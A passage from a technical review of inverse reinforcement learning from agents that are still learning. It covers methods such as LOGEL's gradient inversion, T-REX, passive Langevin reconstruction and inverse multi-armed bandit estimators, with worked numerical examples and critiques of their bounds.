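Usually the observer sees only batches of behaviour, one from each policy. Jacq and colleagues' algorithm fits a policy to each batch, then estimates the KL terms from the fitted policies. Each pair of consecutive policies yields a version of the reward with its own shaping. The algorithm therefore looks for a single reward function that matches every version once a separate shaping term for each pair accounts for the differences. In large problems this search tends to get stuck on rewards that fail in unfamiliar states. Starting it from the log-probabilities of a policy that imitates the last batch avoids the problem.

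They tested the algorithm in the same grid on learners that used four different rules, with 1,000 state-action pairs from each policy. The observer always assumed soft policy improvement, with $1/\beta$ set to 0.7 instead of the true 0.3.

| Learner's rule | Observer's score | Learner's best score | Improvements observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 4.68 ± 0.24 | 4.18 | 3 |
| Soft value iteration | 4.73 ± 0.61 | 3.59 | 20 |
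| Q-learning | 3.65 ± 0.78 | 3.99 ± 0.88 | 50 |
| Random steps towards the optimal policy | 3.95 ± 0.49 | 1.76 ± 2.64 | 10 |

Jacq and colleagues conclude that the observer equals or beats the learner whatever rule the learner uses. The Q-learning results support this less clearly, because the observer's average is lower than the learner's, though the difference is well within the spread of the runs.

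Jacq and colleagues also used simulated robots that learned by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The observer saw 2,048 state-action pairs from each policy. It started by imitating the last policy, then trained on the reward it had recovered. Scores were scaled so that the learner's first observed policy scores 0 and its last scores 1. The observer scored 1.54 with a robot arm (Reacher), 1.40 with a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah) and 1.53 with a four-legged robot (Ant). With the one-legged Hopper it scored −0.99, far worse than the learner's first policy. Hopper often falls over early in training, and Jacq and colleagues suspect that the observer inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding, but they did not test this.

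Scores above 1 are not very surprising, because the experimenters stopped the learner early and trained the observer further. They still show that the recovered reward could lead to behaviour better than the learner's. The experimenters also chose which updates to show for each robot, for example 10 to 20 for the arm and 30 to 40 for the runner. In practice, an observer would have to choose them without knowing the true scores.

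### Inverting a gradient step

Many learning programs change their policy gradually instead of re-evaluating everything and jumping to a new one. They move a list of adjustable numbers, the policy parameters $\theta$, a little in whichever direction most increases the expected return. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, work backwards from such updates to the reward.

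They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features. Let $\psi(\theta)$ be the feature expectations, the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average. The expected return is then $w\cdot\psi(\theta)$. The Jacobian $J_t$ is the table of derivatives of $\psi$ at step $t$, with one row per parameter and one column per feature. It describes how much of each feature the learner would gain by nudging each parameter. The gradient of the return is $J_t w$, so a learner with step size $\eta_t$ changes its parameters by

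$$\Delta_t = \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t = \eta_t J_t w.$$

The reward weights are the only unknown, and the equation is linear in them. With several updates, the observer picks the weights that minimise the total squared error:

$$\hat w = \Big(\sum_t \eta_t^2 J_t^{\top} J_t\Big)^{-1} \sum_t \eta_t J_t^{\top}\Delta_t.$$

Suppose a learner has two parameters and its reward has two features, with a Jacobian that has 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the step size is 0.1 and the parameters change by (0.2, 0.05), then $0.1 \times 2 \times w_1 = 0.2$ and $0.1 \times 1 \times w_2 = 0.05$, so the weights are (1, 0.5). The first parameter changed four times as much as the second, but the first feature has only twice the weight. The other factor of two arises because the first parameter affects its feature twice as strongly as the second parameter affects its own.

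The matrix in brackets has no inverse if some combination of features never affects the gradient. For example, a feature that amounts to potential shaping changes the expected return only by an amount that depends on where the run starts, so its column in the Jacobian is zero. Ramponi and colleagues suggest adding a penalty on large weights in such cases. This yields an answer, but the penalty, rather than the learner's behaviour, then determines the choice among equally good weights.

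The observer normally has to estimate the Jacobian from trajectories. Ramponi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error in the weights is at most of the order of

$$\frac{M}{\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{dq\,\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log dq}{m}} + \sqrt{dq}\right),$$

for $d$ parameters, $q$ features, $n$ trajectories per policy and $m$ updates. $M$ bounds the Jacobian, $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure, and $\lambda$ is small when the updates say little about some combination of weights. More trajectories per policy shrink the whole bound, but more updates shrink only part of it. To see why, suppose there is one parameter and one feature, the true derivative is 1, and each estimate of it is 0.5 too high or too low at random. Least squares then settles at $1/(1+0.25) = 0.8$ of the true weight, however many updates the observer watches.

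This bias did little harm in their tests, which used a grid with five regions, worth −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0 to the learner, and let the observer read the learner's parameters. The batches ranged from 5 to 50 trajectories per policy. With a large enough batch, the observer recovered the reward weights from a single update. With only 5 trajectories per policy, it recovered them by combining several updates.

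### Unknown parameters and step sizes

If the observer doesn't know the step sizes, it can recover only the direction of $w$. The change of (0.2, 0.05) fits weights of (1, 0.5) with a step of 0.1 and weights of (2, 1) with a step of 0.05. Ramponi and colleagues' algorithm, LOGEL, alternates between computing the best weights for the current step sizes and the best step sizes for those weights until neither changes. It requires every step size to be positive, since otherwise it could return the reversed reward and treat the learner's steps as decreasing it.

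When the policy parameters are also hidden, LOGEL first estimates each policy by behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood. The observer could instead fit the first policy, the step sizes and the weights jointly, but this would require derivatives of order up to the number of updates.

On the five-region grid, LOGEL recovered the reward weights of all four types of learner that Ramponi and colleagues tried, including Q-learning. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on the learner that followed the gradient, and needed more updates than LOGEL for Q-learning and soft value iteration. LOGEL also found a useful reward for Hopper, but Jacq and colleagues' method did not. LOGEL's task was easier there, because Ramponi and colleagues gave it two suitable features, the distance moved and the squared size of the action, while the other method had to learn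 its reward with a neural network.

The LOGEL paper reports all the recovered weights for a preliminary test in a driving simulator. A car learned to join a main road, and LOGEL inferred the weights from ten updates.

| | Time | Jerk | Harsh slowing | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | 0.0017 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 | 0.9980 |
| Recovered weight | 0.0401 | 0.0174 | 0.0000 | 0.9424 |

Ramponi and colleagues describe the two rows as quite similar, and the order of importance is right. But relative to a crash, LOGEL overstated the penalty for time about 25-fold and the penalty for jerky driving about 60-fold. A car that optimised the recovered weights might take far greater risks to save a few seconds. One difficulty in the test was that the learner's policy was a set of rules with no gradient, and the observer approximated it with a linear policy.

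### Bundling episodes to estimate a moving policy

Cloning a policy takes many examples of its choices, but a learner that updates after every episode produces only one episode from each policy. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) pool consecutive episodes into bundles and clone one policy from each bundle. If the learner takes small steps, the policies within a bundle are nearly the same.

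The size of the bundle involves the same compromise as the length of a window. Suppose the learner visits a certain state once per episode, and its probability of turning left there starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.002 each time. A bundle of 15 episodes estimates the probability with a standard error of 0.13, and its average is only 0.014 above the starting value. With 150 episodes the standard error falls to about 0.04, but the average is now 0.15 too high. Sivakumar and colleagues bound the expected squared error of the cloned policy by

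$$2D^2 + \frac{4\gamma D}{1-\gamma} + \frac{4}{N}\ln\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}, \qquad D = (B-1)\,\epsilon,$$

where $B$ is the number of episodes in a bundle, $N$ the number of choices in it, $\epsilon$ the most that the policy can change between episodes, and $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies. $D$ is therefore the most that the policy can change within a bundle, and $\delta$ again sets the allowed probability of failure. The last term is sampling noise, which falls as the bundle grows, while the first two grow with $D$.

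The bound is more useful for explaining the compromise than for predicting the error. In the experiments, $\gamma$ is 0.999 and $B$ is 15, so the second term alone exceeds 1, the largest possible error, unless the policy changes by less than 2 parts in 100,000 per episode. The proof also treats the policies in a bundle as independent, although each one develops from the previous one.

Sivakumar and colleagues infer a reward from the cloned policies by assuming that the learner uses a version of REINFORCE, a simple gradient algorithm, with a known step size. After each action, the learner moves its parameters in the direction that makes that action more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward that followed. They train a neural network to output rewards that explain the change in parameters from one bundle to the next, so the observer need not choose features in advance. Many settings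 of a neural network's weights give the same policy, so a difference in weights may not reflect a change in policy. They reduce this problem by starting each clone from the previous one and comparing only the last layer of weights.

The method was tested on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal worth 20 and penalties of 2 to 5 on the other squares. The learner produced 5,000 episodes of 15 steps each, which were grouped into 333 bundles of 15 episodes. A policy trained on the recovered reward earned 57.8 on average, against 57.5 for one trained on the true reward. The first 50 bundles, or 750 episodes, were enough to recover the rough shape of the reward. Estimates were least certain for squares the learner seldom visited, such as the bottom left corner.

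The observer also did well when its cloned networks had 8 or 24 hidden units instead of the learner's 16, but the average fell to 46.9 with 32 units and was 52.2 or 54.9 with extra layers. This sensitivity matters because a person's policy has no known number of units or layers, and one small grid isn't enough to tell how much worse the results might be with other architectures.

### Using only the order

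An observer may know nothing about the update rule except that later behaviour tends to be better. T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues proposed in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), learns a reward from ranked trajectories. It adds up the predicted rewards along each one and models the probability that trajectory $j$ ranks above trajectory $i$ as

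$$\frac{\exp(R_j)}{\exp(R_i)+\exp(R_j)},$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the two totals. If they are 3 and 5, the model gives the second trajectory an 88 per cent chance of ranking higher. Training adjusts the reward until it makes the recorded ranking as probable as possible. When no one has ranked the trajectories, the observer can use the order in which the learner produced them.

Inferring the reward from only the order of the learner's behaviour requires no Jacobian, step size or model of the environment, but the order carries much less information than the steps. For example, a cyclist's later laps may be both faster and more tiring, so a reward for exhaustion would explain the order as well as a reward for speed. Ramponi and colleagues tried T-REX on PPO learners, using the time of each update as the ranking. It approximated Hopper's reward well, though not as well as LOGEL did, and failed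 on the robot arm. They call the comparison unfair because T-REX was not designed for this problem.

### Reconstructing performance from passing gradients

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, Krishnamurthy describes an observer that reconstructs $R(\theta)$, the expected reward of every possible setting of the learner's parameters, rather than a score for each state and action. The observer watches many learners, each of which starts from a random point and takes gradient ascent steps for a while. From each step it can compute a noisy gradient at the point where the learner was, but it is passive, so it cannot ask for a gradient anywhere else.

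The method builds on Langevin dynamics, a random walk that drifts toward higher reward $R$. With the right balance of drift and noise, the walk visits each policy $x$ with a frequency proportional to $\exp(cR(x))$, for a constant $c$. The logarithm of the visit counts therefore gives $R$, up to scale and an added constant. If $c = 1$ and the walk spends 2.7 times as long near one policy as near another, the first policy's reward is about 1 higher.

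An ordinary Langevin walk needs the gradient at its own position $x_k$, whereas the observer has a gradient $g_k$ at the learner's position $\theta_k$. One version of Krishnamurthy's algorithm moves the walk by

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \mu\,K_\Delta(\theta_k - x_k)\,\frac{c}{2\,p_0(x_k)}\,g_k + \sqrt{\mu}\,n_k.$$

Here $\mu$ is the observer's step size and $n_k$ is random noise. The weight $K_\Delta$ is large when the learner is close to the walk and almost zero when it is far away, so distant gradients barely affect the walk. Dividing by $p_0$, the density of the learners' starting points, keeps crowded areas from counting too much.

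Krishnamurthy tested a close variant on a statistical estimation problem with two parameters and two peaks, using 100,000 learners that took 100 steps each. He measured the distance between the distributions produced by the passive walk and by an ordinary Langevin walk, which could choose where to evaluate its gradients. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap, and it was 0.012 for one parameter and 0.020 for the other. In a related test, he compared both walks with a standard sampling method that served as the ground truth. The distances were 0.026 and 0.031 for the passive walk and 0.021 and 0.023 for the ordinary one.

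The results are accurate, but mapping a two-dimensional space took ten million gradients. With many parameters, a learner almost never passes close to the walk, so the walk hardly moves. Krishnamurthy addresses this by collecting a batch of gradients at each step and averaging them, with more weight on those taken closer to the walk. This also removes the need to know $p_0$.

How well this constant-step walk follows a changing reward depends on how often the reward jumps. With the step size of 0.0005 used in the two-peak test, the walk takes on the order of 2,000 updates to respond. If the reward jumps much less often than that, the walk has time to settle after each jump. If it jumps much more often, the walk responds only to the average of the rewards. In the intermediate case, Krishnamurthy shows that the walk behaves like a random process whose rule of motion switches with the reward.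 The visit counts then mix several rewards, so the observer must estimate the current one from recent visits alone.

### When the assumed rule is wrong

A learner can get worse for a time. Suppose someone tries a good restaurant on a bad night, and her probability of choosing it over the alternative drops from 50 to 27 per cent. An observer who assumes soft policy improvement with $\beta = 1$ and ignores later consequences will infer that the restaurant is worth 1 less than the alternative. The order of her choices would mislead T-REX in the same way. A learner can also get worse by taking too large a step, but gradient inversion still recovers the right weights in that case because the parameters moved along the gradient. If the setback comes from a noisy gradient, as in the restaurant example, the observer has to average over many updates.

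Errors also arise when the learner improves steadily but by a different rule. If the true reward gap between two actions is 2.20, $\beta$ is 1 and nothing later depends on the choice, a soft policy improvement would take the learner from 50/50 to 90/10 in one step. A learner that follows the gradient might move only to 52/48, from which soft inversion infers a gap of 0.08. This matters mainly because the method understates some gaps by a larger factor than others. A gradient learner changes its policy fastest in the states it visits often, so it will seem indifferent to what happens in states it rarely visits. This may be why Jacq and colleagues' method failed on Ramponi and colleagues' gradient learner.

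Gradient inversion has a similar weakness. Some learners move every parameter uphill by the same amount, as the optimiser Adam does on its first step. In the earlier example with true weights of (1, 0.5), such a learner might change its parameters by (0.1, 0.1). An observer who assumes a plain gradient step of 0.1 will compute weights of (0.5, 1) and conclude that the learner cares more about the second feature. The observer can't detect the mistake from that update alone, because the computed weights fit it perfectly.

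It is also hard to infer a reward from a learner that has converged. Under soft policy improvement, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are then the same, so the KL term vanishes and leaves $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\pi(a|s)$, one of the rewards that could be inferred from a stationary expert's policy. Gradient inversion does worse, because the parameters stop moving and weights of zero fit that perfectly. T-REX relies on the order of the runs, which is pure noise when they are equally good. The observer can still use the fact that the gradient is zero. If changing a parameter gains one unit of the first feature and loses two of the second, and the learner doesn't change it, its reward weights must be in the ratio 2 to 1. Other methods infer an expert's reward from this condition. Since every successful learner eventually converges, the number of informative updates is limited, and Ramponi and colleagues' bound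 helps an observer decide how many trajectories to collect from each.

All the learners in these experiments were programs. Ramponi and colleagues cite evidence that human learning resembles a gradient method, but nobody can read a person's parameters, and a person may revise a belief after one striking experience instead of taking a small step. An observer who doubts the rule can test it by fitting the weights to some updates and predicting the others. In the Adam example, suppose that the Jacobian's diagonal changes from (2, 1) to (1, 2) later in training. Using the mistaken weights of (0.5, 1), the observer predicts that the parameters will move by (0.05, 0.2). The learner again moves them by (0.1, 0.1), so the observer learns that either the weights or the rule is wrong.

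## How much a learner's choices can reveal

An observer who can't be sure how the learner improves will want to know how much the choices alone could reveal, and the least they need to assume about the learner. Nearly all the results concern the simplest learning problem, the multi-armed bandit.

### Bandits and regret

A multi-armed bandit has one state and a fixed set of actions, or arms, after the levers of slot machines. In each of $T$ rounds the learner pulls one arm and receives a random reward whose average depends only on the arm. It doesn't know the averages, so it has to try the arms to find out which is best. Its regret is what it loses compared with pulling the best arm every time:

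$$\text{regret} = \sum_i \Delta_i\, n_i,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between the best arm's average and arm $i$'s, and $n_i$ is the number of times the learner pulls arm $i$. If two arms pay 1 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4, then 25 pulls of the worse arm cost 10 in regret. A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than $T$, so that its average loss per round shrinks to zero. The best algorithms have regret that grows only as fast as $\ln T$.

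In the inverse bandit problem, the observer sees which arms the learner pulls but not the rewards, and tries to infer each arm's average reward. An expert always pulls the best arm, so the observer can infer only that the other arms are worse, not by how much. A learner has to try the other arms, and how long it takes to abandon one is evidence of how much worse that arm is.

Few researchers have worked on this problem. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) describes Hüyük and colleagues' work as the only work that addresses it directly, although at least two other papers had defined the problem by then.

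### A learner that gives its rewards away

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* gives the example of a learner that follows a strategy called win-stay-lose-shift. Every reward is 0 or 1. After a 1 the learner pulls the same arm again, and after a 0 it switches to another arm at random. Each choice therefore reveals the previous reward exactly, so the observer ends up with the same data as the learner.

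A learner whose choices reveal this much earns less reward than it could. If its two arms pay out 80 and 40 per cent of the time, it spends a quarter of its pulls on the worse arm however long it plays, so its regret grows by 0.1 per round. But an observer who watches 1,000 rounds can estimate the two payout rates with standard errors of about 0.015 and 0.03.

The same paper measures how much an observer can infer from five pulls of a four-armed bandit when the learner follows each of several strategies. The score is the logarithm of the posterior density at the true payout rates. The prior is uniform and scores 0, so an observer with a negative score would have done better to ignore the data.

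| Learner's strategy | Observer knows the strategy | Observer assumes a noisy expert |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with occasional random pulls | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Upper credible limit (a model of human choice) | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index (optimal for discounted rewards) | 0.94 | 0.20 |

When the observer assumed the demonstrator was an expert, the score fell for every learner and was negative for three of the five. Rewards were easier to infer from the more deterministic strategies, since random pulls carry no information about the rewards. When the demonstrator was a noisy expert and the observer knew it, the score was 1.55, higher than for any learner, so an expert is more informative over five pulls. But this expert's mistakes are uniformly random, so further pulls will never show which of the poor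 arms is worse.

### Estimating how poor an arm is

Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, ask how accurately an observer can estimate each arm's average from a single long record. They first prove a limit. Take any bandit whose arms pay out between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and any arm $i$ that isn't the best. There is a second bandit such that, in at least one of the two, the observer's expected error about arm $i$ is at least

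$$\frac{1}{16}\min\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[n_i]}},\,1\right).$$

The limit applies to every learning algorithm and every method of inference, because even an observer who saw all the rewards would have only $n_i$ samples from arm $i$, and their average has an error of order $1/\sqrt{n_i}$. The arms are unrelated, so pulls of other arms give no information about arm $i$.

Surprisingly, an observer who sees no rewards can nearly reach this limit if it knows the learner's algorithm. The easiest case is successive elimination. The learner pulls all the remaining arms in turn, and drops an arm when its average falls below the best average by $2C(n)$, where

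$$C(n) = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}}$$

and $n$ is the number of times it has pulled each remaining arm. Just before the learner drops an arm, the apparent gap is a little less than $2C(n)$, and just afterwards it is a little more. The observer can therefore use $2C(n)$ as its estimate. Suppose $T$ is 10,000. If the learner drops one arm after 300 pulls and another after 1,200, the estimated gaps are 0.50 and 0.25. The learner's own averages are imprecise, and with rewards between 0 and 1 this adds an error of up to about 0.04 to the first estimate and 0.02 to the second.

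A learner that uses upper confidence bounds (UCB) never permanently drops an arm. It adds a bonus $C(n)$ to each arm's average, where $n is the number of times it has pulled that arm, and pulls the arm with the highest total. When it switches from a poor arm back to its favourite, the two totals must be almost equal, so the gap between the averages is about the difference between the bonuses. If the learner has pulled the poor arm 60 times and the favourite 4,000 times, the bonuses are 0.55 and 0.07, and the estimated gap is 0.49. Guo and colleagues prove that for both algorithms the expected error is at most of the order of $\sqrt{\ln(\mathbb{E}[n_i]\sqrt K)/\mathbb{E}[n_i]}$ with $K$ arms, which matches the limit up to the logarithm.

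With two arms, the error is therefore roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\text{regret}}$, so halving the error requires a learner with four times the regret. In $T$ rounds, an efficient learner pulls a poor arm only about $\ln T$ times, up to a constant factor. Extending the record from ten thousand rounds to a hundred million therefore only doubles those pulls and cuts the error by about 30 per cent. Guo and colleagues also analyse learners that explore more because they have larger bonuses. In simulations with two arms, the squared error fell almost exactly in proportion to the regret, as the theory predicts. With four arms, the worst arms were the hardest to estimate because the learner tried them least.

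One use of this is to recover information from old experiments. Engineers looking for the charging protocol that makes a battery last longest try the promising protocols often and abandon the rest. Guo and colleagues simulated such searches with a version of UCB, using battery lifetimes based partly on real data. In the simulations with 20 protocols, they report the observer's estimates for three, all of which improved as the search went on even though the observer saw none of the lifetimes.

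All this depends on knowing the algorithm in some detail. An observer who knows the algorithm's form but not the constant in $C(n)$ can still infer that the arm dropped after 300 pulls is twice as far below the best as the one dropped after 1,200, but can't infer the size of either gap. If the observer knows only that pull counts grow roughly as $\ln T/\Delta^2$, with a constant that may vary from arm to arm, a longer record doesn't reduce the error.

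For some no-regret learners, no method can infer the arms' rewards from the learner's choices. Suppose a learner pulls arms at random for about $T^{2/3}$ rounds and then commits to the arm with the highest average reward. Its regret grows as $T^{2/3}$, slowly enough to count as no-regret. But its random pulls don't depend on the rewards, and its commitment shows only which arm had the highest average. Exploration informs the observer only if the rewards affect how long the learner explores.

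### What low regret alone implies

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what the observer can infer without knowing the algorithm at all. They consider two assumptions about the learner. One is that its regret after $T$ rounds is at most $f(T)$, where $f$ grows more slowly than $T$. The other is that it is Boltzmann-rational given its current reward estimates $\hat R_t$, and that these converge to the true rewards $R^*$ quickly enough that

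$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_a|\hat R_t(a)-R^*(a)| \le f(T).$$

The observer produces a new estimate $R_t$ in every round, which can be scored in several ways. The best-response error is the reward lost by acting on the estimate. The KL error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the Boltzmann policies for the estimated and the true rewards. The norm error is the distance between the two lists of rewards, for example the largest difference for any arm. Suppose the true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0 and the observer's estimate is 1, 0 and 0. The best-response error is zero because the first arm is best under both. With $\beta = 1$ the KL error is 0.023, and the largest difference is 0.5.

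Abdel Sadek and colleagues add up each error over the rounds and ask whether the total can grow more slowly than $T$, which would make the average error approach zero.

| Learner | Best-response error | KL error | Norm error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret, one state | At most $1 + f(T)$ | Impossible | Impossible |
| No-regret, many states | Stated bound of $\lvert S\rvert + f(T)$ | Impossible | Impossible |
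| Converging Boltzmann, one state | Conjectured | Conjectured | Proved |
| Converging Boltzmann, many states | Conjectured | Conjectured | Proved, weighted by visits |

The impossibility proof uses two arms and a learner that pulls the first in every round. This learner has zero regret whether the rewards are (1, 0) or (0.5, 0.5). The observer sees the same record either way, so it makes the same estimates. The two reward lists are 0.71 apart in Euclidean distance, so by the triangle inequality any estimate is at least 0.35 from one of them. For at least one of the two rewards, the total error after $T$ rounds is therefore at least $0.35\,T$. The same argument works for the KL error. With $\beta = 1$, the Boltzmann policies are 73/27 and 50/50, and any predicted policy has a divergence of at least 0.029 from one of them.

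This learner would have had very high regret if the second arm had been better, but the impossibility doesn't depend on that kind of luck. The learner that explores at random and then commits has low regret in every bandit, and it behaves the same way whether the rewards are (1, 0) or (0.75, 0.25).

For the positive result, the observer guesses in each round that the arm the learner pulled last is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. Anyone who acts on this guess copies the learner one round late. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss from the first guess, which the observer makes before seeing any pull, is at most 1. Each later loss equals the learner's loss in the previous round, and those add up to at most $f(T)$, so the total is at most $1 + f(T)$.

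At the end, the observer can also choose the arm the learner pulled most. Suppose a learner has a regret of 20 after 1,000 rounds with four arms. It pulled its most frequent arm at least 250 times, so that arm can be at most 20/250 = 0.08 worse than the best. Low regret lets the observer find a good arm, but it doesn't determine how good the other arms are.

### Copying a learner through many states

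Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that the same argument covers problems with many states if the observer copies the learner's last action in each state, guessing blindly once per state. They give the bound $|S| + f(T)$, where $|S|$ is the number of states, without a separate proof. But they define the error by replaying the episode from the beginning under the observer's policies, which may lead to states that the learner never visited.

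A hall with two doors provides a counterexample. The left door leads to a garden that gives a reward of 1 in every later round, and the right door leads to a cellar that gives none. Neither has an exit. The learner goes left at once and has no regret, so according to the bound the error should be at most 3. But the observer has seen nothing when it makes its first guess. If it guesses the right door, the replay gets stuck in the cellar, and over 1,000 rounds the error is 999. Always guessing left doesn't help, because the garden could be behind the right door instead, and tossing a coin still loses half the total on average.

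The bound does hold if the learner's actions don't affect which state comes next and the observer makes its guesses in the same sequence of states. A blind guess then loses at most 1, as in a bandit. Without such a condition, the observer needs a way to recover from a mistake.

### Low regret as a set of constraints

Since low regret doesn't single out a reward, the observer can instead keep every reward that is consistent with it. Suppose a learner pulls arms A, B and C in 60, 30 and 10 per cent of rounds, and the observer knows that its average regret is at most 0.1. If A is the best arm, the gaps must satisfy

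$$0.3\,\Delta_B + 0.1\,\Delta_C \le 0.1.$$

So B is at most 0.33 worse than A, and C at most 1 worse. B could even be the best arm, by up to 0.17. The constraints only limit the size of the gaps, so equal rewards always satisfy them, and the observer can't rule out indifference.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for problems with many states and several imperfect demonstrators. The observer specifies an upper bound on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the optimum, then keeps the rewards that satisfy all the bounds. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set of rewards, and is guaranteed to shrink it if the new demonstrator has a small enough bound and spends enough time on state-action pairs that nobody had tried. For example, suppose the rewards are non-negative and sum to 1,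 and earlier demonstrators covered 10 pairs. A new demonstrator that spends 40 per cent of its time on other pairs will shrink the set if its bound is below 0.04.

An observer could treat the stages of one learner's progress as separate demonstrators. The early stages would probably cover the most new pairs but also need the loosest bounds, and a loose bound excludes few rewards. The observer would therefore learn less from early mistakes this way than with Guo and colleagues' estimators. Kim and colleagues show that the observer can sometimes recover what is optimal without any near-optimal demonstrator, but one of their conditions is that the relevant bounds are nearly exact, so knowing only an upper limit on how badly a novice performed isn't enough. The recovered set of rewards also still contains the one that values everything equally, so the observer needs another criterion to choose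 a useful reward.

The observer can infer more if it knows part of the payoff. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015) infers how much advertisers value a click by assuming that they bid with low regret. Suppose that, over the whole record, a higher bid would have brought an advertiser 100 more clicks for 200 dollars more, while a lower bid would have lost her 100 clicks and saved 120 dollars. If she has almost no regret, a click must be worth between 1.20 and 2 dollars to her. The known prices serve as a calibration reward and bound the set of possible values from below as well as above. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (2019) extends the setting from a single bid to a choice among many actions whose values may be unrelated.

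### Averaging the choices of a Boltzmann learner

A converging Boltzmann learner is more informative because it never stops choosing the poorer arms. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' estimator applies the Boltzmann rule in reverse to the share $p_t(a)$ of past rounds in which the learner chose each arm:

$$R_t(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\ln p_t(a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a'}\ln p_t(a')\Big),$$

where $|A|$ is the number of arms. Subtracting the average makes the rewards sum to zero, since choices cannot reveal a constant. For shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent and $\beta = 1$, the logarithms are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, with an average of −1.34. The estimated rewards are therefore 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96.

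This is the same pooled estimate an observer would make for a stationary demonstrator. It works for a learner only because the learner is assumed to converge, so its early mistakes become a shrinking share of the record. If the learner in the earlier example, which moved from 50/50 to 90/10, keeps choosing at 90/10, the pooled estimate of its reward gap rises from 0.85 after 200 choices to 1.99 after 2,000, close to the true 2.20.

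With probability at least $1-\delta$, the largest error in any arm's reward at round $t$ is at most

$$\frac{2}{\beta\kappa_t}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|A|(T-1)/\delta)}{t-1}} \;+\; \frac{1}{\kappa_t}\,\frac{f(t-1)}{t-1}.$$

The first term covers chance variation in the learner's choices, and the second covers its mistaken beliefs. Both depend on $\kappa_t$, the smallest probability of any arm under either the observed shares or the true Boltzmann policy. Rare choices matter because the estimator takes logarithms. Recording 9.5 per cent instead of 10 shifts the logarithm by 0.05, but recording 0.5 per cent instead of 1 shifts it by 0.69. If the learner has never chosen an arm, the logarithm is minus infinity, so the guarantee applies only once the learner has tried every arm.

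In the example, $\kappa_t$ is about 0.1. If $f(t)$ is $\sqrt t$ and $\delta$ is 0.05, the bound is 3.4 after 1,000 choices, nearly twice the difference between the best and worst arms. It falls to 0.39 after 100,000 choices. The bound is very loose, since with steady choice probabilities the standard error for the rarest arm after 1,000 choices would be 0.07. Rare actions are still a problem, though, because at $\beta = 5$ a learner chooses an arm that is worse by 2 about once for every 22,000 times it chooses the better one.

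For problems with many states, the estimator treats each state separately and infers action values instead of rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues weight each state's error by the square root of its share of visits, so large errors in rarely visited states add little to the total. This weighted total grows in proportion to the number of states, other things being equal.

They conjecture a bound on the KL error but do not prove it. For a bandit, they expect some method to achieve a total of order $\beta\sqrt{|A|\,T}$, and they conjecture a similar rate for many states. They prove that a KL guarantee would imply a best-response guarantee. In a bandit, weaker versions of both guarantees already follow from the norm bound. If every reward estimate is within $e$ of the truth, the arm that looks best is at most $2e$ worse than the best one, and the KL error is at most $2\beta e$. It remains open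 whether an observer can avoid the factor $1/\kappa_t$, which the conjectured rate does not contain.

A Boltzmann learner with a fixed $\beta$ isn't a no-regret learner, because it never stops choosing poorer arms. At the shares in the example, it loses about 0.39 per round indefinitely. If its $\beta$ rose over time, its loss per round could shrink towards zero, but it would then choose the poorer arms too rarely for an observer to estimate their rewards well.

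### Recovering the learner's own estimates

When the learner stops trying an arm early, its final opinion of the arm may be wrong. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover this opinion instead of the true reward. They study learners like Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each arm from its current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Such a learner explores an arm more if it is uncertain about it. Their reference learner has a simpler formula for the probability of choosing arm $a$:

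$$q_a = v\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - h}{\sigma_a}\right).$$

Here $\mu_a$ is the learner's estimate of the arm's average reward and $\sigma_a$ is the uncertainty in that estimate. The function $v$ rises from 0 to 1, and the threshold $h$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The observer doesn't see $\mu_a$, but it can work out $\sigma_a$. With Gaussian beliefs, uncertainty depends on the prior, the noise in the rewards and the number of pulls, and not on what the rewards were. Inverting $v$ then gives the gap that the learner perceives between its favourite arm $j$ and arm $a$:

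$$\mu_j - \mu_a = \sigma_j\,v^{-1}(q_j) - \sigma_a\,v^{-1}(q_a).$$

Suppose there are two arms, $v$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the prior and noise variances are both 1, so $\sigma^2 = 1/(1+n)$ after $n$ pulls. A learner that has pulled A 24 times and B 8 times has uncertainties of 0.20 and 0.33. If it chooses A with probability 0.8, then $v^{-1}$ is 0.84 for A and −0.84 for B, and the learner believes A is better by 0.45. If it had pulled A 99 times and B 24 times, the same probability would imply a gap of only 0.25, because a more certain learner needs a smaller gap to favour A as strongly. An observer using the Boltzmann rule with a fixed $\beta$ would infer the same gap in both cases.

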